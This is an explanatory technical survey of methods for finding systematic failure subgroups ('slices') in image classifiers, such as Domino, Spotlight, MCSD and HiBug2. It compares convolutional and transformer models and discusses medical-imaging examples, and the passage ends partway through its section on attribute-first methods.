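# Finding systematic failure subgroups in image classifiers, and how convolutional and transformer models compare on them

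## What a failure slice is, and the two kinds of model compared

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "ladle" or "school bus". Developers usually report its overall accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. A classifier can have high accuracy and still fail regularly on one recognisable kind of picture.

Suppose a classifier labels 90% of 10,000 test images correctly and makes 1,000 errors. In 300 of the images the main object lies on its side, and accuracy on those is only 55%. They account for 135 of the errors. The other 9,700 images account for 865, so accuracy on them is 91.1%. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because 300 images out of 10,000 can change it by at most three percentage points. It would be about 88% if the classifier got all 300 wrong and about 91% if it got them all right.

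A slice is a set of images that share a characteristic a person can name, and a failure slice is one on which a given model does clearly worse than on the rest of the data. Other authors use "subgroup", "stratum" or "error slice" for much the same thing. Coherence is the degree to which the images in a set share one nameable characteristic. It is easy to build a set with low accuracy but no coherence. If we put the 1,000 errors from the example into one set, accuracy on that set is zero, but we haven't learned what the classifier is bad at.

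Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a paper on a search method of the same name, give a formal condition. A model *h* has degraded performance on a slice when

E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε

X is an image, Y is its label, and S is 1 for images inside the slice and 0 for images outside it. The score ℓ can simply be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes the two expectations the accuracies inside and outside the slice. The margin ε depends on the application; Eyuboglu and colleagues used ten points of accuracy in their experiments. The worked example meets the definition with that margin, since 55 is less than 91.1 − 10, but it would not with a margin of 40 points, so calling something a failure slice is partly a decision about how large a gap matters. The expectations are over the whole population of such images, so a gap in a sample of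 a few dozen may be due to chance.

Definitions differ slightly on what to compare the slice with. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* uses the model's overall performance instead of its performance on the rest of the data, which changes the gap in the example from 36 points to 35. For a slice that covers half the data, it would halve the gap.

### Why slices stay hidden

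Checking the inequality is easy once someone knows which images belong to the slice, but for most image collections nobody does. An analyst can filter a spreadsheet of patients by age, whereas a photograph usually comes with only a label and its pixels.

The best-known case comes from chest X-rays. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 13 other conditions, using a public dataset of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the X-rays in which it missed a collapsed lung showed no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The dataset didn't record which X-rays showed a drain, so a radiologist labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by hand.

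The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, and pure guessing gives 0.5. About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain, so the easy cases dominated the overall figure. They were also less urgent, because those patients were already being treated, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this phenomenon hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets that affect how a model trains or performs.

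The same worry appears in a later study, *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray*, which excluded all films with drains. Its discussion casts doubt on an earlier detector with an AUC of 0.92 because about half of that detector's pneumothorax images contained a drain.

Medical auditors usually split their test data by recorded attributes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses whatever the records leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that the failures clinicians care about do not always match the metadata available to developers.

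Failure patterns are no easier to spot in ordinary photographs. For a demonstration in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested how well a small off-the-shelf network separates cars from everything else in 50,000 photographs. It made 155 mistakes, which fit on one web page, but a reader who scrolls through them will struggle to find a pattern. A search algorithm then found several candidate patterns, including photographs taken from inside a car.

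Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider three ways to find such subsets. Experts can list and label subclasses in advance, but this protects only against the failures they thought of. They can also read through a model's errors, as happened with the drains, but this works only if someone notices the pattern. The third option is to have an algorithm search for the subsets. In a simple trial, they clustered the network's internal features and got a high-error group of pneumothorax cases in which 17% had drains and a low-error group in which 84% did. The same procedure did not separate the known subclasses in a second dataset, of bone and joint X-rays. Algorithms that search in this way are called slice discovery methods. They take a trained model and labelled data and return candidate failure slices, which a person still has to inspect.

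### Where failure slices come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases and sorted them by cause: rare subgroups, spurious correlations and noisy labels.

A rare subgroup contributes little to the training loss, the error that training minimizes, so a model can reach a low loss without learning the subgroup. One hip X-ray model in the study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues detected 98.1% of fractures overall but 91.1% of cervical fractures, which made up 81 of the 643 cases. The survey also lists object recognition systems that do worse on household goods from low-income and non-Western homes. Rarity alone does not make a model fail, though. Films showing metal hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases in the bone and joint X-rays, but metal is easy to see, and the model did better on these films (AUC 0.98) than on the whole set (0.91).

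A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a label and a feature that does not define it. Chest drains are one such feature, and the violet ink that dermatologists use to mark suspicious moles is another. Melanoma detectors do worse on lesions without ink. Errors also appear when the feature is present without the label, so a model that relies on drains is liable to raise false alarms on healthy lungs that have one. Eyuboglu and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by picking 30,000 celebrity photographs in which neckties and eyeglasses mostly went together (a correlation of 0.8) and training a necktie detector on them. The detector was right for 99.1% of people without a tie, but for only about half of the tieless people who wore glasses.

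In a noisy-label slice, the labels are wrong more often than in the rest of the data. Annotators may disagree about whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or may not know another country's street signs. In the bone and joint X-rays, the dataset labeled as "abnormal" only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease that a radiologist found, and the model's AUC on that subclass was 0.76. Wrong labels in the test data are a separate problem because they make correct predictions count as errors, and the standard photograph datasets contain some of them.

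Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list a fourth cause, subtle visual features, which is distinct from the other three. Their hip model caught 90.0% of the fractures that were hard to see. A slice can also have more than one cause. Degenerative joint disease is both badly labelled and faint on film, and their figures cannot separate the two effects.

Rarity, correlation and label noise are properties of the data, so they are the same for a convolutional model and a transformer trained on the same images. A failure slice that the two models share is therefore weak evidence about either design. The models may still differ in how readily they learn a shortcut or how many examples they need.

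### Hard images, weak classes and adversarial examples

A model misclassifies some images for reasons that apply to no others. A blurred photograph of a kettle is hard to classify, but it belongs to a slice only if the model also fails on other blurred photographs. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) note in *CB-SLICE* that some of the groups search algorithms find reflect noise rather than a systematic fault. They therefore rank candidate groups by whether the model makes the same mistake throughout the group and by how closely the images resemble one another.

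A weak class is harder to distinguish from a slice, because a class is itself a nameable characteristic. If a model recognises only 60% of ladles, the set of all ladles meets the formal condition above, but finding it requires no discovery method because the labels already identify it. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses a stricter comparison within a single class. The error rate on images with some attribute must be much higher than on images of the same class without it. Ladles in a drawer would then qualify only if the model did much worse on them than on other ladles.

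An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a model fail, often with changes too small to notice. The changes exploit the model's numerical weaknesses and don't have to correspond to anything a person could name. A failure slice, by contrast, consists of ordinary images of a kind that will keep appearing when people use the model.

### How the two kinds of model process a picture

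A convolutional model slides small grids of numbers called filters, typically three by three, across the picture. At each position, it computes how well the pixels underneath match the filter's pattern. In AI Engineer's *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* (2026), Isaac Robinson stresses the main advantage, which is that the same filter applies everywhere, so the model doesn't have to learn a pattern again for each place. Early layers respond to edges and colours. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones and respond to larger arrangements such as wheels or faces.

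ResNet, the classic convolutional model, introduced the skip connection, which adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. Each block then has to learn only a correction to its input, which made it practical to train much deeper networks. ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, averages its final features over all image positions to get 2,048 numbers, and a last layer converts these into one score per class.

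A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches. For example, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds a learned code for its position. It then applies attention, which computes how relevant every other token is to each token and updates each one with a weighted mixture of them all. The very first layer can therefore combine information from opposite corners, whereas in a ResNet that information has to pass through many small filters first. However, the ViT's design does not guarantee the same response to the same object in a different place, so the model has to learn this from data.

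Attention also takes a lot of computation on large pictures. With 196 tokens, it compares about 38,000 pairs. Doubling the picture's width and height gives 784 tokens and about 615,000 pairs, sixteen times as many, while the computation for convolution only quadruples.

Swin, a later transformer, avoids this by using locality, as convolution does, and computing attention only within small windows of neighbouring patches. The next layer shifts the windows so that information can pass between patches on either side of an old boundary. ConvNeXt keeps convolution for moving information between positions but takes much of its layout from transformers. It cuts the picture into patches of four by four pixels at the start, alternates a mixing step with a step that processes each position separately, and uses the transformer's way of rescaling numbers between steps. According to Robinson, ConvNeXt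 beat both ViT and Swin on the standard ImageNet comparison.

These hybrids help identify why two models fail differently. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and ViT-B (the "base" size) has 86 million. If ResNet-50 fails on a slice where ViT-B succeeds, the cause could be convolution, size or an older training recipe. ConvNeXt and Swin come in similar sizes and share more of their layout, so a difference between them is more likely to be due to convolution or attention.

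### Pre-training, ImageNet, embeddings and CLIP

Most image models first learn general visual features from a large collection of images, which is called pre-training, and then go through a shorter round of training for a particular task. Researchers usually pre-train on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 object classes and another 50,000 for validation. Each class has only 50 validation images, so a slice covering a fifth of a class contains ten of them.

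Pre-training can also work without labels. In masked pre-training, the developer hides many of an image's patches and trains the model to reconstruct them from the visible ones. Robinson argues that ViT overtook convolution mainly because large-scale pre-training supplies the knowledge about space that its architecture lacks. He also credits fast attention code borrowed from language models. But pre-training is less specific to transformers than he suggests. According to the article accompanying the AI Engineer talk, ConvNeXt V2 brought masked pre-training to convolutional models, and the recent DINOv3 family includes ConvNeXt versions.

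Differences in pre-training are easy to mistake for differences between architectures. Google pre-trained its widely used ViT-B on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, so the model differs from a ResNet-50 trained on the usual 1,000 classes in both training data and architecture. DeiT, a ViT trained only on the 1,000-class version, allows a fairer comparison.

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, arranged so that similar items lie close together. For example, the 2,048 numbers near the end of ResNet-50 are an image embedding. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, places images and sentences in the same embedding space. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how CLIP's image encoder and text encoder are trained on about 400 million image–text pairs from the web, which moves each image's embedding closer to that of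 its own caption and further from those of other captions. To classify an image, a user writes the candidate labels as text and picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's.

A search method can use CLIP's shared space to group similar images and then find words for the group, as Domino does. Researchers can also test CLIP itself for failures. OpenAI released it with both ResNet and ViT encoders, according to Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools.

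### Which image encoders people use in 2026

An image encoder is the part of a system that turns a picture into an embedding. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 70 encoders as the visual input to language models. A few recur in this year's papers. *Revisiting Model Stitching* uses the "large" ViT versions of CLIP, Google's SigLIP 2, DINOv2 and DINOv3. *Visual Product Search Benchmark* (2026) includes Meta's Perception Encoder, which was pre-trained on about 2.3 billion image–text pairs. *The Spatial Blindspot of Vision-Language Models* (2026) discusses AIMv2, which is trained to generate both image patches and text.

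Downloads have changed more slowly. Bourdois (2025), in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, found that CLIP was the most downloaded vision model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Listings there show 33 million downloads for the large ViT version of CLIP, 2.2 million for Google's ViT-B, and about 306,000 for Microsoft's copy of ResNet-50, although other publishers offer their own copies of ResNet-50. Convolutional models are still widely downloaded. One version of MobileNetV3, a tiny convolutional classifier, had 22.9 million downloads on the site in a month. theCUBE Research (2026) reports that no model published in 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded over a seven-month period.

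These download counts are rough, because a "download" is a request for certain files within the past 30 days, and automated systems make many such requests (Friedman, 2026, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). Still, they fit Roboflow's recommendation to use a ResNet, EfficientNet (another convolutional model) or ViT trained on the user's own images when the list of classes is fixed.

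ResNet-50 and ViT-B are old models, and small by current standards, but people still build on them. Findings about their failures apply fairly directly to classifiers that a factory or clinic trains for itself. These findings may not hold for SigLIP 2 or DINOv3, where the pre-training has changed as much as the architecture, so the tests need to be repeated on those encoders.

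## Finding slices by clustering errors

If a classifier fails on one kind of picture, its errors should form a dense patch in an embedding space, where similar pictures lie close together. One family of slice discovery methods looks for such patches without information about what the pictures show, and a person or a second model then works out what the pictures in each patch have in common. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, call this order "slice-then-tag". The methods search held-out images because a network usually classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, leaving few errors to study.

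The methods differ in how they define a patch and in whether they search the classifier's own embedding or that of an outside model such as CLIP.

### Searching the classifier's own features

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduces George, a method that takes each image's activations from the classifier's last layer before the output. It compresses them with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and then clusters each class separately. Standard clustering often missed small groups, where failures tend to be, so George also looks for finer splits and keeps only those that form cohesive clusters. George was designed to retrain the classifier to do better on its worst cluster, but the clusters are also useful without the retraining.

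Sohoni and colleagues tried George on a network that separates malignant from benign skin lesions with an AUC of 0.957. About half of the benign photographs contain a brightly coloured patch, which makes them easy to classify. George separated the photographs with patches from the rest. In 70% of runs it also split off a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. The network's AUC on the biopsied lesions was only 0.875.

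Because George clusters one class at a time, it cannot find a failure that runs across classes. It also needs many images per class. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon et al. (2021) could not use George on the ImageNet validation set because the clustering failed when dividing each class's 50 images into smaller groups.

Their own method, Spotlight, also searches the classifier's last layer, but it looks for one patch at a time and ignores class boundaries. It gives image *i*, with features xᵢ, the weight

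kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

The weight is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 further out, faster when τ is larger. The algorithm adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible while keeping the sum of the weights at or above a minimum. Without the minimum, the spotlight could shrink onto the single worst image. d'Eon and colleagues tried minimums between 0.1% and 10% of the data and chose 2% for images, because smaller spotlights had no visible theme and larger ones covered too much. To find another patch, the algorithm reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and runs again.

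On a ResNet-18 that predicts gender from faces, Spotlight found five groups of errors, which contained faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, Black faces in poor lighting, and Asian faces. The images with the highest individual losses had no such structure. On ImageNet, the groups contained people at work; tools; green plants, often with an animal hiding in them; food and people posing; and dogs. These groups are broad partly because the spotlight size was set to 2% of the 50,000 images, or 1,000 images. A slice of ten images of ladles in a drawer is far too small for Spotlight to find at that setting.

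### Domino: embed, slice, describe

Domino takes the idea of using errors in the search from Spotlight, but it uses a different embedding, finds a set of groups instead of a single patch, and describes the groups automatically. It needs the classifier's predictions but not its internal features, so it also works on a model that is only available through a web service.

The first step is to embed every validation image with CLIP or a similar model. CLIP represents X-rays poorly, so Eyuboglu and colleagues trained encoders on pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports.

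The second step is to find the slices. A simple approach would be to attach each image's loss to its embedding as one more number and run ordinary clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that this often fails, probably because the extra number gets lost among all the others. They use a mixture model instead, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups and estimates what each group looks like. In Domino, every group has a size, a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of embeddings, a distribution of true labels and a distribution of predicted labels. The log-likelihood measures how well a set of groups accounts for the *n* images:

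ℓ(φ) = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The outer sum runs over images and the inner sum over groups. For image *i*, zᵢ is the embedding, yᵢ the true label and ŷᵢ the prediction. Sⱼ denotes membership in group *j*, and φ denotes all the parameters the model estimates. Because the label and the prediction enter the formula separately, the model distinguishes a missed car from a false alarm, whereas Spotlight's loss can be the same for both.

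The exponent γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. When γ is zero, the model clusters images that look alike. As γ grows, it increasingly groups images on which the classifier made the same kind of mistake, whether or not they look alike.

Take an invented classifier that separates cars from everything else, and suppose the fitting has so far produced two groups, both made up entirely of cars. Group A contains ordinary street scenes and is nine times as large as group B, which contains cars under snow. The classifier misses 5% of the cars in A and 70% of those in B. Now consider two photographs of cars that it missed. One car is half covered in snow, and its embedding is three times as likely under A as under B. The other stands in a dark street without snow, and its embedding is fifty times as likely under A. The probability that each belongs to the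 snow group depends on γ:

| γ | Half-covered car | Car in a dark street |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 34% | 3% |
| 2 | 88% | 30% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For the half-covered car at γ = 2, group A scores 0.9 × 3 × 0.05² = 0.00675 and group B scores 0.1 × 1 × 0.7² = 0.049, so the probability of B is 0.049 / 0.05575, or 88%. Every image in both groups is a car, so the term for the true label is 1 and doesn't affect the result. At this setting the half-covered car joins the snow group and the car in the dark street probably stays out. At γ = 10 both cars join, and the snow group is less coherent.

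Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments. This is less extreme than it looks in the table, because Domino typically compresses its embeddings to 128 dimensions, where an image can easily be more than fifty times as likely under one group as under another. They advise users to lower γ if the slices look incoherent and to raise it if the classifier does well on them.

Domino estimates the groups by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each image belongs to each group, as in the table. The second re-estimates each group's size, centre, spread, label frequencies and prediction frequencies, weighting each image by those probabilities. No round can lower the log-likelihood, but a bad starting point can leave the procedure stuck on a poor solution. When Eyuboglu and colleagues started it from a plain clustering of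 the embeddings, they got groups that mixed correct predictions with false alarms. They now start each group from one combination of true and predicted label, such as cars that the classifier labelled as something else.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns the ones whose true and predicted labels differ most in frequency. The snow group is 100% cars, but the classifier labels only 30% of it as cars, so the difference is 0.7 for each of the two labels and 1.4 in total. For the street scenes it is 0.1. A group with equal numbers of missed cars and false alarms would score zero however many errors it contained. Starting the groups from separate kinds of error makes such a group less likely.

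The third step describes each slice in words. The average embedding of the snow group is probably close to that of the phrase "a photo of a car", which is accurate but doesn't mention the snow. Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, then compares the result with a list of phrases.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for cars and one for snow. The snow slice averages (0.9, 0.4) and all cars average (0.9, 0.1). The word "car" is at (1, 0) and "snow" is at (0, 1). Domino subtracts the car average from the slice average, which leaves (0, 0.3). It then scores each phrase by its dot product with the result, which means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. "Snow" scores 0.3 and "car" scores 0. Without the subtraction, "car" would score higher than "snow", at 0.9 to 0.4.

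Domino can describe slices only with phrases from the list it is given. For ImageNet, Eyuboglu and colleagues combined "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays, they used physicians' reports. Domino also returns a best-matching phrase for every slice, even if the images in it have nothing in common, so a fluent description is not evidence that the slice is coherent.

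Newer methods still build on Domino, which recovered 36% of the known slices in its own benchmark. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* applies the same mixture model to combined embeddings of medical images, text and scanner metadata. Alblas and colleagues keep Domino's outline but change each part. They subtract the class average before clustering instead of afterwards, so that the clusters reflect surroundings more than the main object. They replace the mixture model with UMAP compression and a standard clustering algorithm that ignores the classifier's predictions, and measure each cluster's accuracy only afterwards. They also replace the list of phrases with a language model (GPT-5 mini), which takes a collage of ten images from each cluster and describes what they share.

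The method was tested on a dog-breed classifier that was right on 90% of 887 test images. It found nine clusters, with themes such as snow, puppies and dogs lying on furniture, but left 53% of the images unclustered. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a cluster described as having cluttered backgrounds, blur and varied lighting. That cluster has only 14 images, four of which were misclassified. Fourteen images drawn at random would include four or more errors about 4% of the time, and this was the worst of nine clusters, so its low accuracy could easily be due to chance.

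Their experiment on military vehicles from three videos of the war in Ukraine went worse. Accuracy was 81% and 88% on two of the videos and 45% on the third, which was of low quality. The clusters mostly reproduced the split between videos, which was already clear from the file names. The worst cluster came almost entirely from the low-quality video, but the language model's description of it was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which leaves out image quality.

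### A failure as a direction

In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) use a linear classifier instead of clustering. For each class, they train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the CLIP embeddings of held-out images. The SVM finds the flat boundary that best separates the images the original classifier got right from those it got wrong. An image with embedding *z* gets the score w·z + b, where the vector *w* is perpendicular to the boundary and *b* is a constant. The more negative the score, the more the image resembles the errors, so the direction from positive to negative scores represents the failure.

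A caption has an embedding in the same space, so the SVM can score captions too. Take *r*, the embedding of a plain caption such as "a photo of a car", and *c*, that of a more specific one such as "a photo of a car in snow". The score is

w · (c − r) / ‖c − r‖

The subtraction leaves only what the extra words add, and the division makes captions comparable. The caption with the most negative score describes the failure. Domino subtracts the class average for a similar purpose, but Jain and colleagues describe the direction itself and don't need a cluster's average.

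An SVM with a flat boundary can capture only simple patterns, so if the errors in a class have little in common, it will do badly at predicting errors on unseen images. Jain and colleagues therefore use its accuracy on those images to measure how systematic the failure is. To check this measure, they trained a series of classifiers to tell old from young faces in celebrity portraits, strengthening the link between age and gender in the training data each time. The SVM's accuracy closely followed the strength of the link.

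In these portraits, the hard cases were old women and young men, who were rare in the training data. They made up 33% of the images but 89% of those that the SVM flagged as likely errors, and the SVM identified them more consistently than Domino did. In another test, Jain and colleagues took 20 broad classes with five subclasses each and removed most of the training images of one subclass per class. The top caption, chosen from the five subclass names, matched the underrepresented subclass in 80% of the classes, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

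Jain and colleagues also applied the method to cases without a planted failure. One network detected fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and misclassified 12.6% of the films without fluid. The SVM flagged 28.1% of these films, so it must have flagged many that the network had classified correctly. Front-to-back films, which are usually less clear than back-to-front ones, made up 38% of the films without fluid, 55% of the errors and 60% of the flagged films. This suggests that the network does worse on front-to-back films, although the SVM's direction may also reflect the blur and low brightness visible in the flagged films.

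The main limitation is that each class gets only one direction. If a classifier misclassifies both cars in snow and photographs taken from inside a car, the SVM will capture the more prominent failure or a mixture of the two. Jain and colleagues leave separating multiple failures within a class to future work.

### Optimising for error and coherence together

Domino promotes coherence only indirectly, by fitting compact clusters of embeddings. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) quantifies coherence and maximises it together with the error. The method links each image to its *k* nearest neighbours in the embedding space. The manifold compactness of a set is the number of links within it divided by the number of images, so ten images with 30 links among them have a compactness of 3.

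The name comes from the idea that real images fill only a thin, curved surface (a manifold) inside the embedding space. Two points may be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and short links between neighbours follow the surface better. To test the measure, Yu and colleagues divided CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity portraits, by hair colour, by gender and then by both. Compactness rose with every division, as it should if it measures coherence. Variance, the more obvious choice, was sometimes larger in the narrower group.

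Their method, MCSD, gives each image a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights to maximise

Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ  subject to  Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn

Here ℓᵢ is the classifier's loss on image *i*, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image *j* is among the nearest neighbours of image *i* and 0 otherwise. The first term rewards errors, the second rewards compactness, and λ sets the balance between them. The slice can contain at most a fraction α of the data. An off-the-shelf solver finds the weights, and the images with the highest weights form the slice. To look for another slice, the user removes the first and runs the method again.

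Yu and colleagues compared MCSD with Domino and Spotlight on 886 test cases from the benchmark by Eyuboglu and colleagues, each with a ResNet-18 and a weak slice that was known in advance. The score is precision-at-10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the known one:

| Method | Spurious correlation | Rare subgroup | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
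| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also had the highest compactness in all three columns. This is weaker evidence than its precision lead of about 9 to 11 points over Domino, because the method directly maximises compactness but not precision.

They then trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Its accuracy was 76.4% on blond people, 34.6% on the slice Domino found and 33.8% on MCSD's. The random samples that Yu and colleagues print from MCSD's slice are all blond men, while those from Domino's are a mixture with somewhat more men than women. Spotlight found a slice with even lower accuracy (26.3%), but it was less compact.

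On chest X-rays of healthy patients, where the model was right 91.0% of the time, accuracy was 63.3% on MCSD's slice and 88.4% on Domino's. Domino's slice, at 2.6 points below the model's overall accuracy on these patients, would not count as a failure slice under the ten-point margin that Eyuboglu and colleagues use. The sampled films in MCSD's slice were all side views. For ill patients, MCSD and Domino tied at 31.5%, and Spotlight again found a slice with lower accuracy (19.5%). MCSD is therefore better at finding a group that a person can recognise than at finding the group with the most errors. A recognisable group is usually more useful, because a developer can collect more photographs of blond men but can't do much with an unexplained set of errors.

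### Causes that leave no trace in the embedding

Clustering can find a cause of errors only if the embedding contains information about it. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* gives a reason to doubt that it always does. Training encourages a network to ignore properties of an image that don't affect the right answer, such as scanner noise. If the network's features contain no information about noise, clustering them will not group the noisy X-rays together, even if noise causes the errors.

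Sohoni and colleagues counter that a network computes its answer from its final features, so it would be equally accurate on two groups of images with the same distribution of features. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the groups' features differ, and a larger gap means a larger difference.

These arguments are compatible. If snow shifts the features of cars towards those of boulders, snowy cars will differ from other cars, as Sohoni and colleagues would expect. But mud may shift the features in the same direction, and it may be impossible to tell from the features which cars are snowy and which are muddy. Clustering would then find a group of errors that mixes the two causes.

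When Sohoni and colleagues ran George on a classifier for blond hair, the best-matching cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but blond men made up only 14% of the cluster. With embeddings from BiT, an outside model pre-trained on a very large image collection, blond men made up 93% of the cluster, but it contained only 68% of them. On the other three datasets, however, the classifier's own features led to better retrained models than BiT's embeddings did.

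Eyuboglu and colleagues kept Domino's algorithm fixed and changed only the embedding. For natural images, the trained classifier's own features scored nearly 15 points lower in precision-at-10 than CLIP or BiT. The gap with CLIP was much smaller for spurious correlations, presumably because a network that relies on eyeglasses to detect neckties has to represent eyeglasses. Jain and colleagues give another reason to avoid the classifier's own features. A network can memorise the few old women in its training set, and their features may then look nothing like those of old women in the test set.

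An outside embedding also helps when comparing two models, because the same embedding can be used for both. Sohoni and colleagues report that a network's architecture can greatly affect whether its features reveal subclasses. So if a search through a ResNet's own features finds a slice and a search through a ViT's does not, the ViT may still be failing on those images.

Clustering with an outside embedding such as CLIP depends on whether the embedding records the nuisance. Alblas and colleagues tested this by adding motion blur, snow, rain or one of two kinds of blackout to every dog photograph, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 38%. They embedded the images with Meta's Perception Encoder, a CLIP-type model. The images fell into three clusters that largely followed the type of damage: snow with rain, blur with one kind of blackout, and the other kind of blackout nearly alone.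 Severity did not affect which cluster an image joined. This kind of embedding therefore records such damage, but the test is weaker evidence about slight changes in sharpness or noise, since even the mildest damage had a severity of 20%.

Konforti and colleagues object to outside embeddings for a different reason. CLIP can show what the misclassified images have in common, but that may not be what misled the classifier. For example, the cars a classifier misses might all stand in snow, but it might miss them because of the low winter sun. The group's method, CB-SLICE, avoids this problem by working on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE groups errors by the concepts the model got wrong and tests which concepts matter by changing their values. This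 bases the explanation on the model's own calculation, but an ordinary ResNet or ViT has no concept layer, so CB-SLICE can't compare those models without modifying them.

The chest X-ray study clusters images by their frequencies instead of by embeddings. A Fourier transform splits each image into wave patterns, from coarse ones (gradual changes from light to dark) to fine ones (edges, texture and noise). The method averages the strength of patterns of the same fineness across all orientations, which reduces each image to a short curve. It then groups images whose curves have a similar shape. It compares the curves by correlation, so the overall brightness of the spectrum doesn't matter.

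The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to detect collapsed lung tissue, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and fluid around the lungs. All the training films came from one hospital dataset, and most of the test films came from three others. When the researchers split the pooled test films into between two and ten clusters, the network's AUC varied more between clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and class proportions, in some cases nearly twice as much. ResNet-50 and EfficientNet showed the same pattern.

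A second kind of clustering left some films in clusters of fewer than ten, and the researchers pooled these as outliers. The network did worse on the outliers than on the whole test set in seven of the nine combinations of condition and outside hospital, and slightly better in the other two. The average absolute change in AUC was 0.103, compared with 0.077 for the better of two established methods for detecting unusual images. That average counts improvements as successes, but the frequency method also found the largest average drop in AUC when increases were allowed to offset decreases, at 0.086 compared with 0.025 and 0.032 for the other two methods.

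For fluid around the lungs, the network's AUC was 0.835 on all films from the US National Institutes of Health and 0.645 on the worst group. Splitting the same films by age, gender or direction of view gave no group below 0.824. The worst group consists of pooled outliers, which share only unusual frequency curves. The researchers could not explain such differences by anything visible in the films or by patient demographics alone. Because the group has no characteristic that a person can name, it is not a slice, despite its large gap in performance. A hospital could still use the method to flag films on which the network is less reliable.

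The study also didn't run Domino or any other embedding-based search on the same films. Its results show that frequency is related to failure, but they don't show that such a search would have missed these groups. All three networks were convolutional, so the study didn't test whether vision transformers fail on the same films.

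## Finding slices by naming visual attributes first

A group of errors that nobody can describe, like the X-rays with unusual frequency curves, is hard to fix. Other methods avoid this problem by starting with the description. A language model, or a vision-language model that accepts both pictures and text, lists attributes on which the images differ, such as the object's pose, and the possible values of each attribute, such as "standing" and "lying down". These values are called tags. A model then tags every image, and a program calculates the classifier's accuracy on each combination of tags. The combinations with low accuracy are the candidate slices.

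When images are tagged with visual attributes before being grouped into slices, every slice has a name and is coherent as long as the tags are right. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, call this order "tag-then-slice" and prefer it mainly for that reason. They give "a photo of setup by banana" as an example of the slice descriptions clustering can produce that don't help a developer.

### How HiBug2 chooses attributes and tags

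Chen and colleagues interviewed engineers and studied common errors before designing HiBug2. They concluded that some errors come from the training data, through rare cases or spurious correlations, and others from the difficulty of the task, for example when something hides part of the object. HiBug2 prompts a GPT model separately for each source of error. For data problems, GPT compares pairs of images from the dataset and lists attributes on which they differ. For task difficulty, it lists attributes that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart.

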